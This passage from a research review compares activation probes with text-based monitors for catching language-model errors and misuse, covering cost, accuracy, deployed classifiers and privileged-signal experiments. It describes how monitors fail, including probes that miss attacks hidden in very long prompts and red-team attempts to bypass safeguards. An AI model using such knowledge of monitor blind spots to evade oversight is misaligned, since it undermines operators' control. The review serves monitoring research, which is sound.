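Averaging over both models cancels out any general advantage one may have as a predictor. With only the question as input, self-prediction averages 0.755 and prediction of the other model averages 0.743. Self-prediction is also ahead in two pairs of smaller models, by 0.005 and 0.009. Models may predict themselves slightly better than they predict each other, but the advantage is too small to matter much for monitoring, and differences of this size could be noise.

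Once the predictors see the answers, Qwen is clearly better at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly. They found a similar pattern when five models judged one another's answers without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84. On Mistral-7B's answers, Qwen3-8B scored 0.84 and Mistral-7B itself scored 0.63.

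They then dropped self-prediction and trained a single Qwen3-8B predictor on the records of eight models. For Llama3.1-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the same predictor trained on Llama3.1-8B's record alone. The shared predictor had eight times as much data in total, so the comparison is not like for like, but it is fair for anybody who has the records. The shared predictor also scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

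Xiao and colleagues also hid parts of the input to find out what the predictor relied on. For Llama3.1-8B, the shared predictor scored 0.781 with only the question, 0.852 when it also saw which option the model chose, and 0.890 with the full response. Nearly three-quarters of its improvement over guessing was available before the target model wrote anything. Most of the gain from seeing the chosen option presumably comes from knowing the right answer, and the further gain from seeing the full response from its phrasing and reasoning.

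An outside reader can be smaller than the model it monitors. The 8-billion-parameter predictor scored 0.849 on Llama3-70B's answers, while asking Llama3-70B whether they were right scored 0.584, though Llama3-70B had no training for that task. The predictor also ranked answers to TriviaQA questions well after training only on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.896. Its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, but adjusting them with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced that to about 3.

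The main reply to Xiao and colleagues is that they never tested a probe. All their predictors, fine-tuned or not, judge from text. A fine-tuned Llama computes activations much like the original Llama's when it reads a question, so training could in principle have taught it to use any private signal in them. It gained little from predicting itself, which is some evidence that no strong signal is easy to reach. But a probe reads a chosen layer directly, whereas fine-tuning has to route the information through the rest of the network to a "yes" or "no".

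Another weakness is that models tend to fail on the same questions. A probe on an outside model that mostly tracks which questions are hard for that model will score well on these shared failures, which can hide any information found only in the first model's own activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) therefore compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's, on questions where one model is right and the other wrong.

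### Errors that look like correct recall

An outside reader would have a clear advantage on errors that leave no trace in the activations. The false associations that Cheang and colleagues identified, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", come close to this. The researchers attribute this to how the model processes the subject's name. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the vectors at the name's tokens were about 5% shorter for guesses than for correct answers, a sign that the model had stored less about the subject. For false associations, the vectors were about as long as for correct answers, and attention then carried just as much information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

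By the time the model produced its answer, guesses formed a distinct cluster, while false associations were mixed in with correct answers. On a standard measure of separation, which runs from −1 to 1, guesses scored 0.40 against correct answers and false associations scored 0.002.

If two kinds of case produce the same activations, no probe can tell them apart, however complex it is and however much data it trains on. This would limit a probe's overall AUROC, which is the average of its AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. If 29% of errors are false associations, as on Llama's most popular subjects, a probe that detected all other errors perfectly but performed at chance on false associations would have an AUROC of 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5, or about 0.86.

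An outsider needs very little information to detect guesses. Cheang and colleagues scored each question by the number of Wikipedia page views its subject gets, which requires no access to the model. This score separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. So a crude measure of obscurity catches most of the errors that activations reveal most clearly.

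The case for a ceiling is weaker than it first looks. The probe scored 0.69 on false associations, so their activations differ from those of correct answers. Page views, like token probabilities, did no better than chance on them (0.48), so the activations held information that these outside scores lacked. But at one typical threshold, a detector caught 60% of the false associations while wrongly flagging 32% of correct answers.

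The probe that scored 0.69 read only the final layer, and Orgad and colleagues often got their best results from earlier ones. The questions also covered only a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and the Obama sentence is just an illustration. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* suggests that the source of a truth signal depends on what the model knows. For popular subjects, the signal comes mainly from information passing from the question to the answer, and for obscure ones from patterns in the answer itself. If so, a probe may be able to learn something about truth even on subjects the model knows a lot about, which is where false associations arise.

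Cheang and colleagues also did not test a language model as the outside reader. Such a reader would catch the error in "Chicago" if it had learned that Obama was born in Honolulu. But most language models are trained on similar text, and a reader that had learned the same false association would accept the answer.

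## The case from cost, speed and early warning

A probe might be worth running even if a good text monitor could catch every error that the probe catches. The target model has already computed the activations, and reading them takes almost no extra compute, so a company can check every answer without waiting for it to be complete. This argument requires only a reasonably accurate probe and an operator with access to the activations, and it holds even if the activations contain no information that an outside reader lacks.

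### What each monitor costs

A common measure of computation is the number of arithmetic operations. A linear probe on an activation vector of d numbers needs d multiplications and about d additions per token, or about 2d operations. A language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, use the 2N approximation, which leaves out an attention term that stays small in texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

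Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion parameters and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers. It uses about 140 billion operations per token, so reading a 300-token question and writing a 200-token answer takes about 70 trillion operations. The table shows what four monitors would add to that. The two text monitors also read 100 tokens of instructions, and the last row assumes that the program processes the question only once.

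| Monitor | Calculation | Operations | Share of the cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on every token | 500 × 16,384 | 8.2 million | 0.00001% |
| 8-billion-parameter model reads the text | 600 × 16 billion | 9.6 trillion | 14% |
| 70-billion-parameter model reads the text | 600 × 140 billion | 84 trillion | 120% |
| Target model writes ten more answers | 2,000 × 140 billion | 280 trillion | 400% |

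The smaller text monitor needs over a million times as many operations as the probe, but switching to the probe would cut the total bill by only about 12%. That saving matters to a service that answers millions of questions a day, but hardly at all to a hospital that checks a few hundred. Sampling ten more answers and looking for contradictions is much harder to justify than using the text monitor, because it multiplies the bill by five.

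A text check can also use less computation by building on the target model's existing processing of the conversation. An operator could add a 20-token question at the end asking whether the answer is right. This would take about 2.8 trillion operations, or 4% of the computation used to answer. McKenzie and colleagues mention this kind of saving but did not test how it would affect accuracy. Models are often bad at evaluating their own answers, as Llama3-70B was in the test by Xiao and colleagues.

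The table leaves out the work of building the monitor. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and a new target model generally needs a new probe, but an operator can set up a text monitor by writing a prompt.

### A probe in front of a text monitor

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with text monitors most directly on both compute and accuracy. Their probes detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. This differs from detecting wrong answers, though mistakes matter most in such conversations.

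The researchers used GPT-4o to generate about 8,000 training examples. Their first attempts relied too heavily on telltale words, so they had GPT-4o invent a range of situations, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a classifier based only on which words each message contained, and removed the examples it classified most easily. The probe took activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

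They tested the probe on six other datasets, including medical records, tool use and conversations about mental health. Its average AUROC was above 0.91, close to that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and it used about a millionth of the computation. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes. Human labels matched GPT-4o's 86.7% of the time, more often than they matched one another (77.6%).

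The probe did worse than the best text monitor when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the text monitor caught 55%. The probe was also easily misled by wording. It classed a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

Probes improved a lot with a few examples from the setting where they would be used. McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labelled conversations from the test domains raised the probes' average AUROC to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any text monitor. They did not give the text monitors the same examples, so this result doesn't show that probes learn better from them.

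These strengths and weaknesses suggest using a probe as the first of two stages. The probe scores every answer, and a text monitor reads only those the probe flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the operator sets the probe's threshold low enough to catch 90% of errors at a false-positive rate of 30%. The probe then flags 45 wrong answers and 285 correct ones. Suppose also that the 8-billion-parameter text monitor catches 80% of the errors it reads and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If the two monitors make their mistakes independently, the text monitor reads 330 answers instead of 1,000, catches 36 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags about 14 correct answers.

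| System | Errors caught | False alarms | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor alone | 40 | 48 | 14% |
| Probe, then text monitor | 36 | 14 | 5% |

The two-stage system catches fewer errors because the probe does not pass the five it misses to the text monitor. If the text monitor would have missed those five anyway, the first stage causes no additional misses. So the more accurate the rival view's claim that text reveals the same errors, the safer it is to use a probe to select what the text monitor checks.

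McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the text monitor the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, where the probe was least certain, and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, sending 40% of the conversations worked as well as sending all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter monitor that was worse than the probe improved the combined result. However, no combination beat running the best text monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, on every conversation.

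The median rule suits the test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes, but it would be a poor choice for catching rare errors. If only 5% of answers are wrong, most answers near the median score are probably correct, so forwarding the highest-scoring answers makes more sense.

### Catching errors as the model writes

Unlike a later alarm, one raised while the model is still answering can stop a user from reading a false statement or save the computation needed to finish a bad answer. It can also show where the problem is, which is useful in a long answer that mixes true and false statements.

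In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details by scoring each token as the model writes it. They chose these details because each occupies a definite stretch of text. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for evidence and labelled each detail as supported or not. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected unsupported details with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ.

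Obeso and colleagues raised the probe's score to 0.90 by also training adapters, small sets of extra weights, inside the target model. The adapters change the model, so the researchers had to add a penalty during training to limit the effect on its output.

Errors in the labels limit what we can conclude from these scores. In a check with 904 errors added to text based on Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The main comparisons are also with measures of the model's uncertainty, so they don't show how the probe would fare against a capable outside reader. A system that checks each claim against the web can find facts that the target model never learned. But a single sentence may contain dozens of claims, each needing several searches, whereas the probe needs searches only for its training labels.

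In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) check whole claims instead. According to Shin's (2026) seminar slides on the paper, a second language model splits the answer into single claims, a model turns each claim into an activation vector, and a probe uses the vector to predict whether the claim is true. The method uses an automatic fact-checker only to label the training data.

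Han and colleagues report that their method, which uses only one answer, performs comparably to methods that sample many. In the worked example above, that would avoid up to 280 trillion operations. But the second model has to write out the claims, so the method takes more computation than a dot product per token and cannot flag an error until there is a claim to extract. The vectors can also come from a smaller open model. This makes the method usable on answers from other models, but it means the method may not depend on the target model's own activations.

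In one application, the probe saves more computation than it uses. Reasoning models often reach an answer in their chain of thought and then keep checking it at length. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to decide when to stop the reasoning. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each part and grade it. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of each part to predict whether its answer was right.

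For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. Its probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average, so a stopping rule could use them directly. Without the probe, the model got 88.6% of the problems right. Stopping as soon as the probe gave an answer at least a 90% chance of being right produced the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. Lowering that threshold to 85% raised the savings to 24% and reduced accuracy to 88.2%, or about two fewer correct answers on the 500-problem test set.

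Zhang and colleagues compared the probe only with stopping after a fixed number of answers. For a similar number of tokens, the probe gave 87.4% accuracy and the fixed rule gave about 82.5%. A simple text rule, such as stopping when the model reaches the same answer twice, might have achieved much of the saving. The result therefore shows that the probe is useful, but not that it is more useful than checking the text.

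The probe also gave some warning before the model stated an answer. Its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% at the halfway point and 79% at its best. But about 77% of the answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been more accurate than the probe at the first two points and nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence of a real signal, but it was measured at the end of each part, when the model had already stated its answer.

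### What developers run

Developers have adopted activation probes mainly to detect misuse. Anthropic's earlier system used separate language models to check prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this added 23.7% to the cost of running the target model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads activations from every layer as the model processes each token, and the system smooths the scores so a single odd token doesn't set off an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, classifies the text of the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45.

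Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month, ending on January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment alongside the existing safeguards. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation that a single text classifier would need to read all the traffic. In about 198,000 attempts to get past the system, testers found one serious weakness.

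The probe has a large weight in the final score partly because of its low cost and partly because it complements the text classifier. On past attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier therefore caught more attacks than either did alone. An earlier workshop abstract, *Activation Monitoring*, also reports that probes and text classifiers make different errors. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

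The system also shows that early warning doesn't require activations. Anthropic's text classifier can read an answer in batches while the target model is still writing it, and reusing its earlier computation limits the compute needed. A classifier that reads only the question can give a warning even sooner. The probe's advantage is that it can check every token with negligible extra compute.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty was large enough that most of the settings they compared could have been equally good.

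The simplest probe, a linear one that averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore scored short windows of tokens and used the highest score. This probe missed 3% of the same attacks, although they had trained it only on shorter prompts.

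Neither company's paper reports using probes to check whether ordinary answers are correct, and the probes' success against misuse is weak evidence that they would work for this. A request for help with an attack is in the text the model reads, so the model's activations are likely to represent it. But as Kazei argues, the activations need not represent whether an answer is correct. Training data for checking correctness is also harder to get. A language model can generate examples of forbidden requests from a written list of rules, but labelling answers as right or wrong requires knowing the truth.

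OpenAI researchers have tested probes for correctness on the company's own GPT-4o, though only as an experiment. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) had the model answer each question in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, five times. With enough training data, every kind of probe they tried was substantially better at detecting wrong answers than asking GPT-4o whether the answer was right. But they kept only questions that it got right all five times or wrong all five times, so every answer to a given question had the same label, and a monitor could in principle have scored perfectly from the question alone. They did not compare the probes with a text model fine-tuned for the task.

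Monitoring of AI agents still usually relies on text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published two documents about monitoring on December 2, 2026. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It lists mistakes among the things a monitor may need to detect, and cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that language models are now commonly used to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both.

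Taylor and colleagues also found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the frontier models AISI tests, and that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected. If models' written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what they are doing, the assumption that a text monitor could find the same errors as a probe will be less safe, and the choice between them will no longer be mainly about cost.

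## Whether any of the signal belongs to the model alone

Whether a text monitor could replace a probe depends on whether the target model's activations hold a privileged signal, meaning information about the model's correctness that an outside observer cannot recover. If they do, every outside observer will miss some errors. The question comes from research on introspection. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same records. Xiao and colleagues found almost no such advantage for correctness, but their predictors judged from text. Tomer Ashuach and colleagues make the comparison with probes in *Masked by Consensus*.

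### Reading one model to predict another

Ashuach and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B answer questions from five datasets, and marked each answer right or wrong. For each target model, they trained two kinds of linear probe to predict those marks from activations at the last token of the question. An own probe reads the target model's activations, while an outside probe reads another model's activations for the same question. This is the only difference between them, since both are trained on the target model's marks. To predict Qwen's errors from Llama's activations, for example, the researchers gave each question to Llama and trained the probe to predict whether Qwen had answered correctly.

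Like Seo and colleagues, the researchers treat an activation vector h as a mixture of question-side and model-side information, which they call public and private:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

If the information found only in a model's own activations doesn't help predict whether its answers are correct, a probe trained on those activations has no built-in advantage over a probe trained on another model's activations. The second probe should then predict correctness better whenever the other model represents the question better.

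Each of the three models was both a target and an outside reader. A fourth, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, was only an outside reader, because it turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions. TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with 10,000 questions each, and Mintaka, with 4,000, test factual recall. The researchers left out the supporting documents that normally come with HotpotQA so that the models had to answer from memory. The other two datasets are MATH, with 10,000 problems, and GSM1K, with about 1,000 grade-school problems.

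On the full test sets, a model's own probe had no reliable advantage over outside probes. On mathematics, own probes were level with the best outside probe or slightly behind it for all three models. On factual questions, they scored between 0.012 below and 0.002 above it for Llama and Qwen, while Gemma's led by about 0.02 on each dataset. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just represent questions better.

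This helps anyone who can't get the target model's activations. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) uses an open model's activations to predict which of several models, including closed ones, will answer a question correctly. At its best, the system closed about 46% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for every question.

### How agreement hides a private signal

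Ashuach and colleagues point out that these results don't rule out a privileged signal, because the errors that models share can hide one. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose Llama and Qwen are either both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions, and an outside probe detects perfectly whether Llama will be right but contains no other information. Used to predict Qwen's correctness, the probe would be right on those 800 questions and wrong on the other 200. Its 80% accuracy would hide its lack of any information specific to Qwen.

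The researchers therefore scored the probes again on the disagreement subset, the questions that one of two models gets right and the other gets wrong. Each pair of models had about 1,600 to 2,300 such questions on TriviaQA and 800 to 970 on Mintaka. The table shows the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers.

| Target and questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
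|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, all | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Gemma, disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Llama, all | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Llama, disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| Qwen, all | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| Qwen, disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

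On factual disagreements, a model's own probe did better in all nine comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. Small neural networks used as probes gave the same pattern. On mathematics, a model's own probe still had no consistent advantage.

The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues connect this to the way a model gradually retrieves its own stored facts as it processes the question. Neither mathematics dataset showed a consistent advantage at any depth.

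The researchers then added Qwen-3-32B, a larger model, as both a target and an outside reader. As a target, it had small but significant own-probe advantages on TriviaQA (0.022) and HotpotQA (0.015) and none on Mintaka. As an outside reader, it left the factual gains of the three smaller models unchanged, although two of the three Mintaka gains were no longer significant. So a reader several times larger was no better at recovering whatever the own probes detected.

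### What "about 5%" means

The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to mistake for five points of AUROC. The figure is actually the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the own probe closes:

share closed = (own − outside) / (1 − outside)

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the probe on the model's own activations scores 0.525, the gain is 0.025, which is 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score of 1. Across the nine factual comparisons, the gain averaged 0.022, and the share of the gap closed averaged 4.5%.

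Because the paper reports both numbers, the formula can be turned around to recover the scores themselves:

outside = 1 − gain / share closed

The own probe's largest gain over the outside probe was 0.081, for Gemma on TriviaQA at the best layer. This closed 15.5% of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score of 1. The outside probe therefore scored about 1 − 0.081/0.155 = 0.48, and the own probe about 0.56. On all TriviaQA questions, the same calculation gives 0.75 for the outside probe and 0.78 for the own probe.

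The other factual comparisons are similar. For the layer averages, the recovered outside scores range from about 0.48 to 0.56 and the own scores from 0.50 to 0.57, give or take 0.02 for rounding. These ranges are consistent with the charts in the paper's appendix, which plot the scores on axes from about 0.48 to 0.60.

These AUROCs are too low for a monitor to be much use on such questions. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.56 gives scores that follow bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong answers, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of correct answers would catch just over a quarter of the errors, while flagging 20% of answers at random would catch 20%. An operator also can't tell which questions belong to the disagreement subset without running a second model and knowing the right answers.

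So in the study's best case, the advantage is statistically clear but the probe barely works. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that model-specific activations carry signals that black-box tools miss and could help with monitoring. Their results support the claim about missed signals only for outside readers that see just the question. They did not test a black-box monitor that also sees the answer, as such monitors normally do.

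### A subset that works against the outside probe

Using the disagreement subset to measure a privileged signal puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Suppose a probe reads Llama's activations to predict whether Gemma will answer correctly. Over all the training questions, signs that Llama will succeed are good evidence that Gemma will too, so the probe learns to rely on them. On the disagreement subset, however, Llama succeeds exactly when Gemma fails. The better the probe detects signs of Llama's success, the worse it scores, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.

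Part of the gap may therefore come from misleading information in the other model's activations. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the outside probe scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so a probe on Gemma's own activations would have beaten it even with no information. The score also doesn't show that Llama's activations lack information about Gemma, because misleading information may have outweighed it.

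Ashuach and colleagues avoided a related problem by not training new probes on the disagreements alone. Such a probe could get a perfect score by reversing Llama's success signal, without any information about Gemma. But the original probe relies on a signal that changes sign on the disagreements, so keeping it also distorts the comparison, in the opposite direction.

The result is still decent evidence that activations carry some model-specific information about factual recall. An outside probe can be misled in this way only if Llama's activations contain information about Llama's success in particular. If all the models' activations held the same public information in equally readable form, we wouldn't expect probes trained on a model's own activations to do better for all three models. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much of the information is model-specific, and it doesn't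 rule out that a better outside reader could infer the same thing.

The growth with depth doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either. As a model retrieves facts, its activations should become more informative about whether it has succeeded. That helps the model's own probe in later layers, but it also makes an outside probe on those layers more misleading.

In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues answer a different objection, that disagreements are unusually hard questions and that the shift to harder questions happens to favour own probes. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. In the recovered scores for Gemma on TriviaQA, the outside probe did fall further, by about 0.27 compared with about 0.22 for the own probe. But the outside probe would also be expected to fall further if the subset misleads it,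 so this reply does not address the problem of the reversed signal.

A second distortion affects both kinds of probe. Suppose a weak model solves 40% of moderate problems and 10% of hard ones, a strong model solves 90% and 30%, and their successes are otherwise independent. With 100 problems of each kind, they would disagree as follows.

| | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Only the weak model is right | 4 | 7 |
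| Only the strong model is right | 54 | 27 |

The problems that only the weak model solves are mostly hard, while those that only it fails are mostly moderate. A probe that measures difficulty perfectly therefore has an AUROC of 0.70 for the weak model over all 200 problems, but only 0.35 on the 92 where the two models disagree. Something similar may have happened with Llama on MATH, where the recovered scores are around 0.4 for both its own probe and the outside probe. Low scores on the disagreement subset are thus a poor guide to how much information a model's activations carry about its errors in general.

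Marking errors also matter more on the subset of questions where the two models disagree than on a full test set. A factual answer was marked correct if it contained any accepted name for the right answer, so a model that used an unlisted name was wrongly marked incorrect. Suppose 5% of each model's marks are wrong at random, and the two models really agree on 800 of 1,000 questions. About 76 of those 800 would then look like disagreements and make up nearly a third of the subset. Random errors push both probes' scores towards 0.5. If the errors instead reflect how one model tends to word its answers, that model's own probe might learn to predict them.

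The embedding model could have been a fairer comparison because it does not answer questions, so it has no correct answers of its own that could mislead a probe. But the paper defines the subset by comparing two models' answers, and does not explain how the disagreements were chosen for a model that gives no answers.

### Why facts and mathematics differ

Ashuach and colleagues attribute the contrast to what makes each kind of question hard. Whether a model can correctly state a birthplace depends on what its training data contained and what it retained, which can differ between models. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem's structure, which every model can extract from the question.

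Another experiment gives some support to this. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses A, B, and C", and trained probes on the target model's activations for that text. The probes kept about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and just over half on Mintaka. On GSM1K, they fell to chance, because terms like "savings account" reveal little about how many steps a problem needs. On MATH, they kept about three-quarters, probably because a word like "eigenvalue" indicates an advanced topic.

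Much of the factual signal therefore reflects the model's familiarity with the things a question mentions. That familiarity is partly shared by all models, as with famous subjects, and partly specific to the target model. The experiment can't separate the two because it uses only the target model's activations.

A model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its incorrect ones, so a probe trained on correctness may learn the model's opinion instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) built cases in which the model's opinion and correctness conflict. Probes trained in the usual way often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. In all four models tested, a direction associated with the model's opinion transferred between mathematics and factual recall, but one associated with correctness did not.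 A probe on a model's own activations could therefore detect something private to that model and still miss the errors about which the model is confident.

The evidence for the negative result on mathematics is stronger for MATH than for GSM1K, because each pair of models disagreed on 2,500 to 3,000 MATH problems but only 142 to 216 GSM1K problems. With 180 evenly split questions, a single AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than most of the gains on factual questions. When the researchers added Qwen-3-32B as an outside reader, the deficits of the models' own probes on GSM1K disagreements grew to between 0.09 and 0.17, but the results on the full GSM1K set did not change. This suggests that the larger deficits are due more to an unusual mix of problems in the disagreement subset than to Qwen-3-32B being an unusually good reader.

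The contrast may have a simpler explanation, which may also apply to the weak GSM8K results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. By the last token of a factual question, the model may have largely retrieved the answer, but on a maths problem it still has up to 2,048 tokens of working to write. A private signal that is absent at this point could still appear later.

Evidence from early in the working suggests that probes still mostly read difficulty there. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two possibilities with an identity that follows from the definition of AUROC:

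AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A score based only on difficulty gives every attempt at a problem the same value, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. If a test includes only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC could come from difficulty alone.

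Bulut applied this to 128 MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had attempted 256 times each. After four tokens of working, a probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. Ranking attempts by how often the model's other attempts at the problem succeeded gave 0.981. Among attempts at the same problem, the probe scored 0.496, and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested up to 512 tokens. A probe trained to compare such attempts found a small signal, with an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens.

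This shows that the early probe had almost no information about how a particular attempt was going. The difficulty it detected may still have been specific to the model, because a problem can be hard for one model and easy for another. The disagreement test is useful here because it measures differences between models.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline that used only public features beat every pre-answer activation probe on a reasoning task when tested under transfer to new conditions. The features were four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt.

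The 48-token probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gave a more positive result on synthetic logic questions. It was tested on 73 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, and it scored the correct answer higher in 74% of them. Because both answers in a pair address the same question, the signal reflected the particular attempt rather than the question's difficulty. But the fine-tuned text reader did about as well here too, so the signal was also available in the text.

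### Experiments that could settle it

Ashuach and colleagues note that their main results cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and leave out tasks such as coding and commonsense reasoning. They add that their probes may miss some of the information in the activations. Because their evidence is correlational, they propose changing the activations along the direction a probe finds to see whether the model's accuracy changes. That experiment would test whether the model uses the signal, but not whether an outsider could recover it.

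A fairer comparison would use a third model's activations, Qwen's, to predict whether Gemma or Llama is right on questions where they disagree. Qwen may agree with either, so its success signal isn't reversed by construction. If Qwen resembles Llama, its signal will lower a probe's accuracy when Gemma is the target and raise it by a similar amount when Llama is, so averaging over both targets should largely remove the effect. The models and datasets in *Masked by Consensus* would be enough for this test.

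The outside readers also need to include models closely related to the target. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues argue that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is just the extreme case. Later studies of models' ability to predict or explain their own behaviour conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and each other and found no advantage for self-prediction, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more informative than those from other models. If a closely related model could match the target's own probe, the signal would be specific to a family of models, and an outsider with access to the related model could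 recover it.

The most decisive experiment would control what the target model has learned. Researchers would choose a set of facts, remove a random half of them from the training data, and train one model on the full data and a twin on the rest. They would then test the twin on all the facts the first model had learned. An outside reader that sees only the questions can't tell which facts were removed, so it should do no better than chance at predicting which ones the twin gets wrong. If a probe on the twin's activations reliably predicted those errors, it would have a privileged signal relative to that reader, and no reversed signal from another model could inflate the result.

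Parts of this already exist. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, compares models trained with and without selected facts. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, the researchers delete every sentence that mentions both Warsaw and Poland, including under other names. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) provides facts designed to be removed from training data, to study how knowledge passes between languages.

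Choosing carefully what to delete would help researchers identify the signal. If they delete only sentences that link Warsaw to Poland, the twin's training data will still contain a good deal about both. A probe that detects the twin's failure would then have to be responding to the missing fact. If they also delete other mentions of a rare subject, a probe could succeed by detecting that the subject is unfamiliar. The false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied suggest that the first kind of failure will be much harder to detect with probes.

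For monitoring, the outside reader should get a second try in which it can see the twin's answers, because a reader that knows the deleted facts could reject the wrong answers.

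## How much activations add once the outputs are fully used

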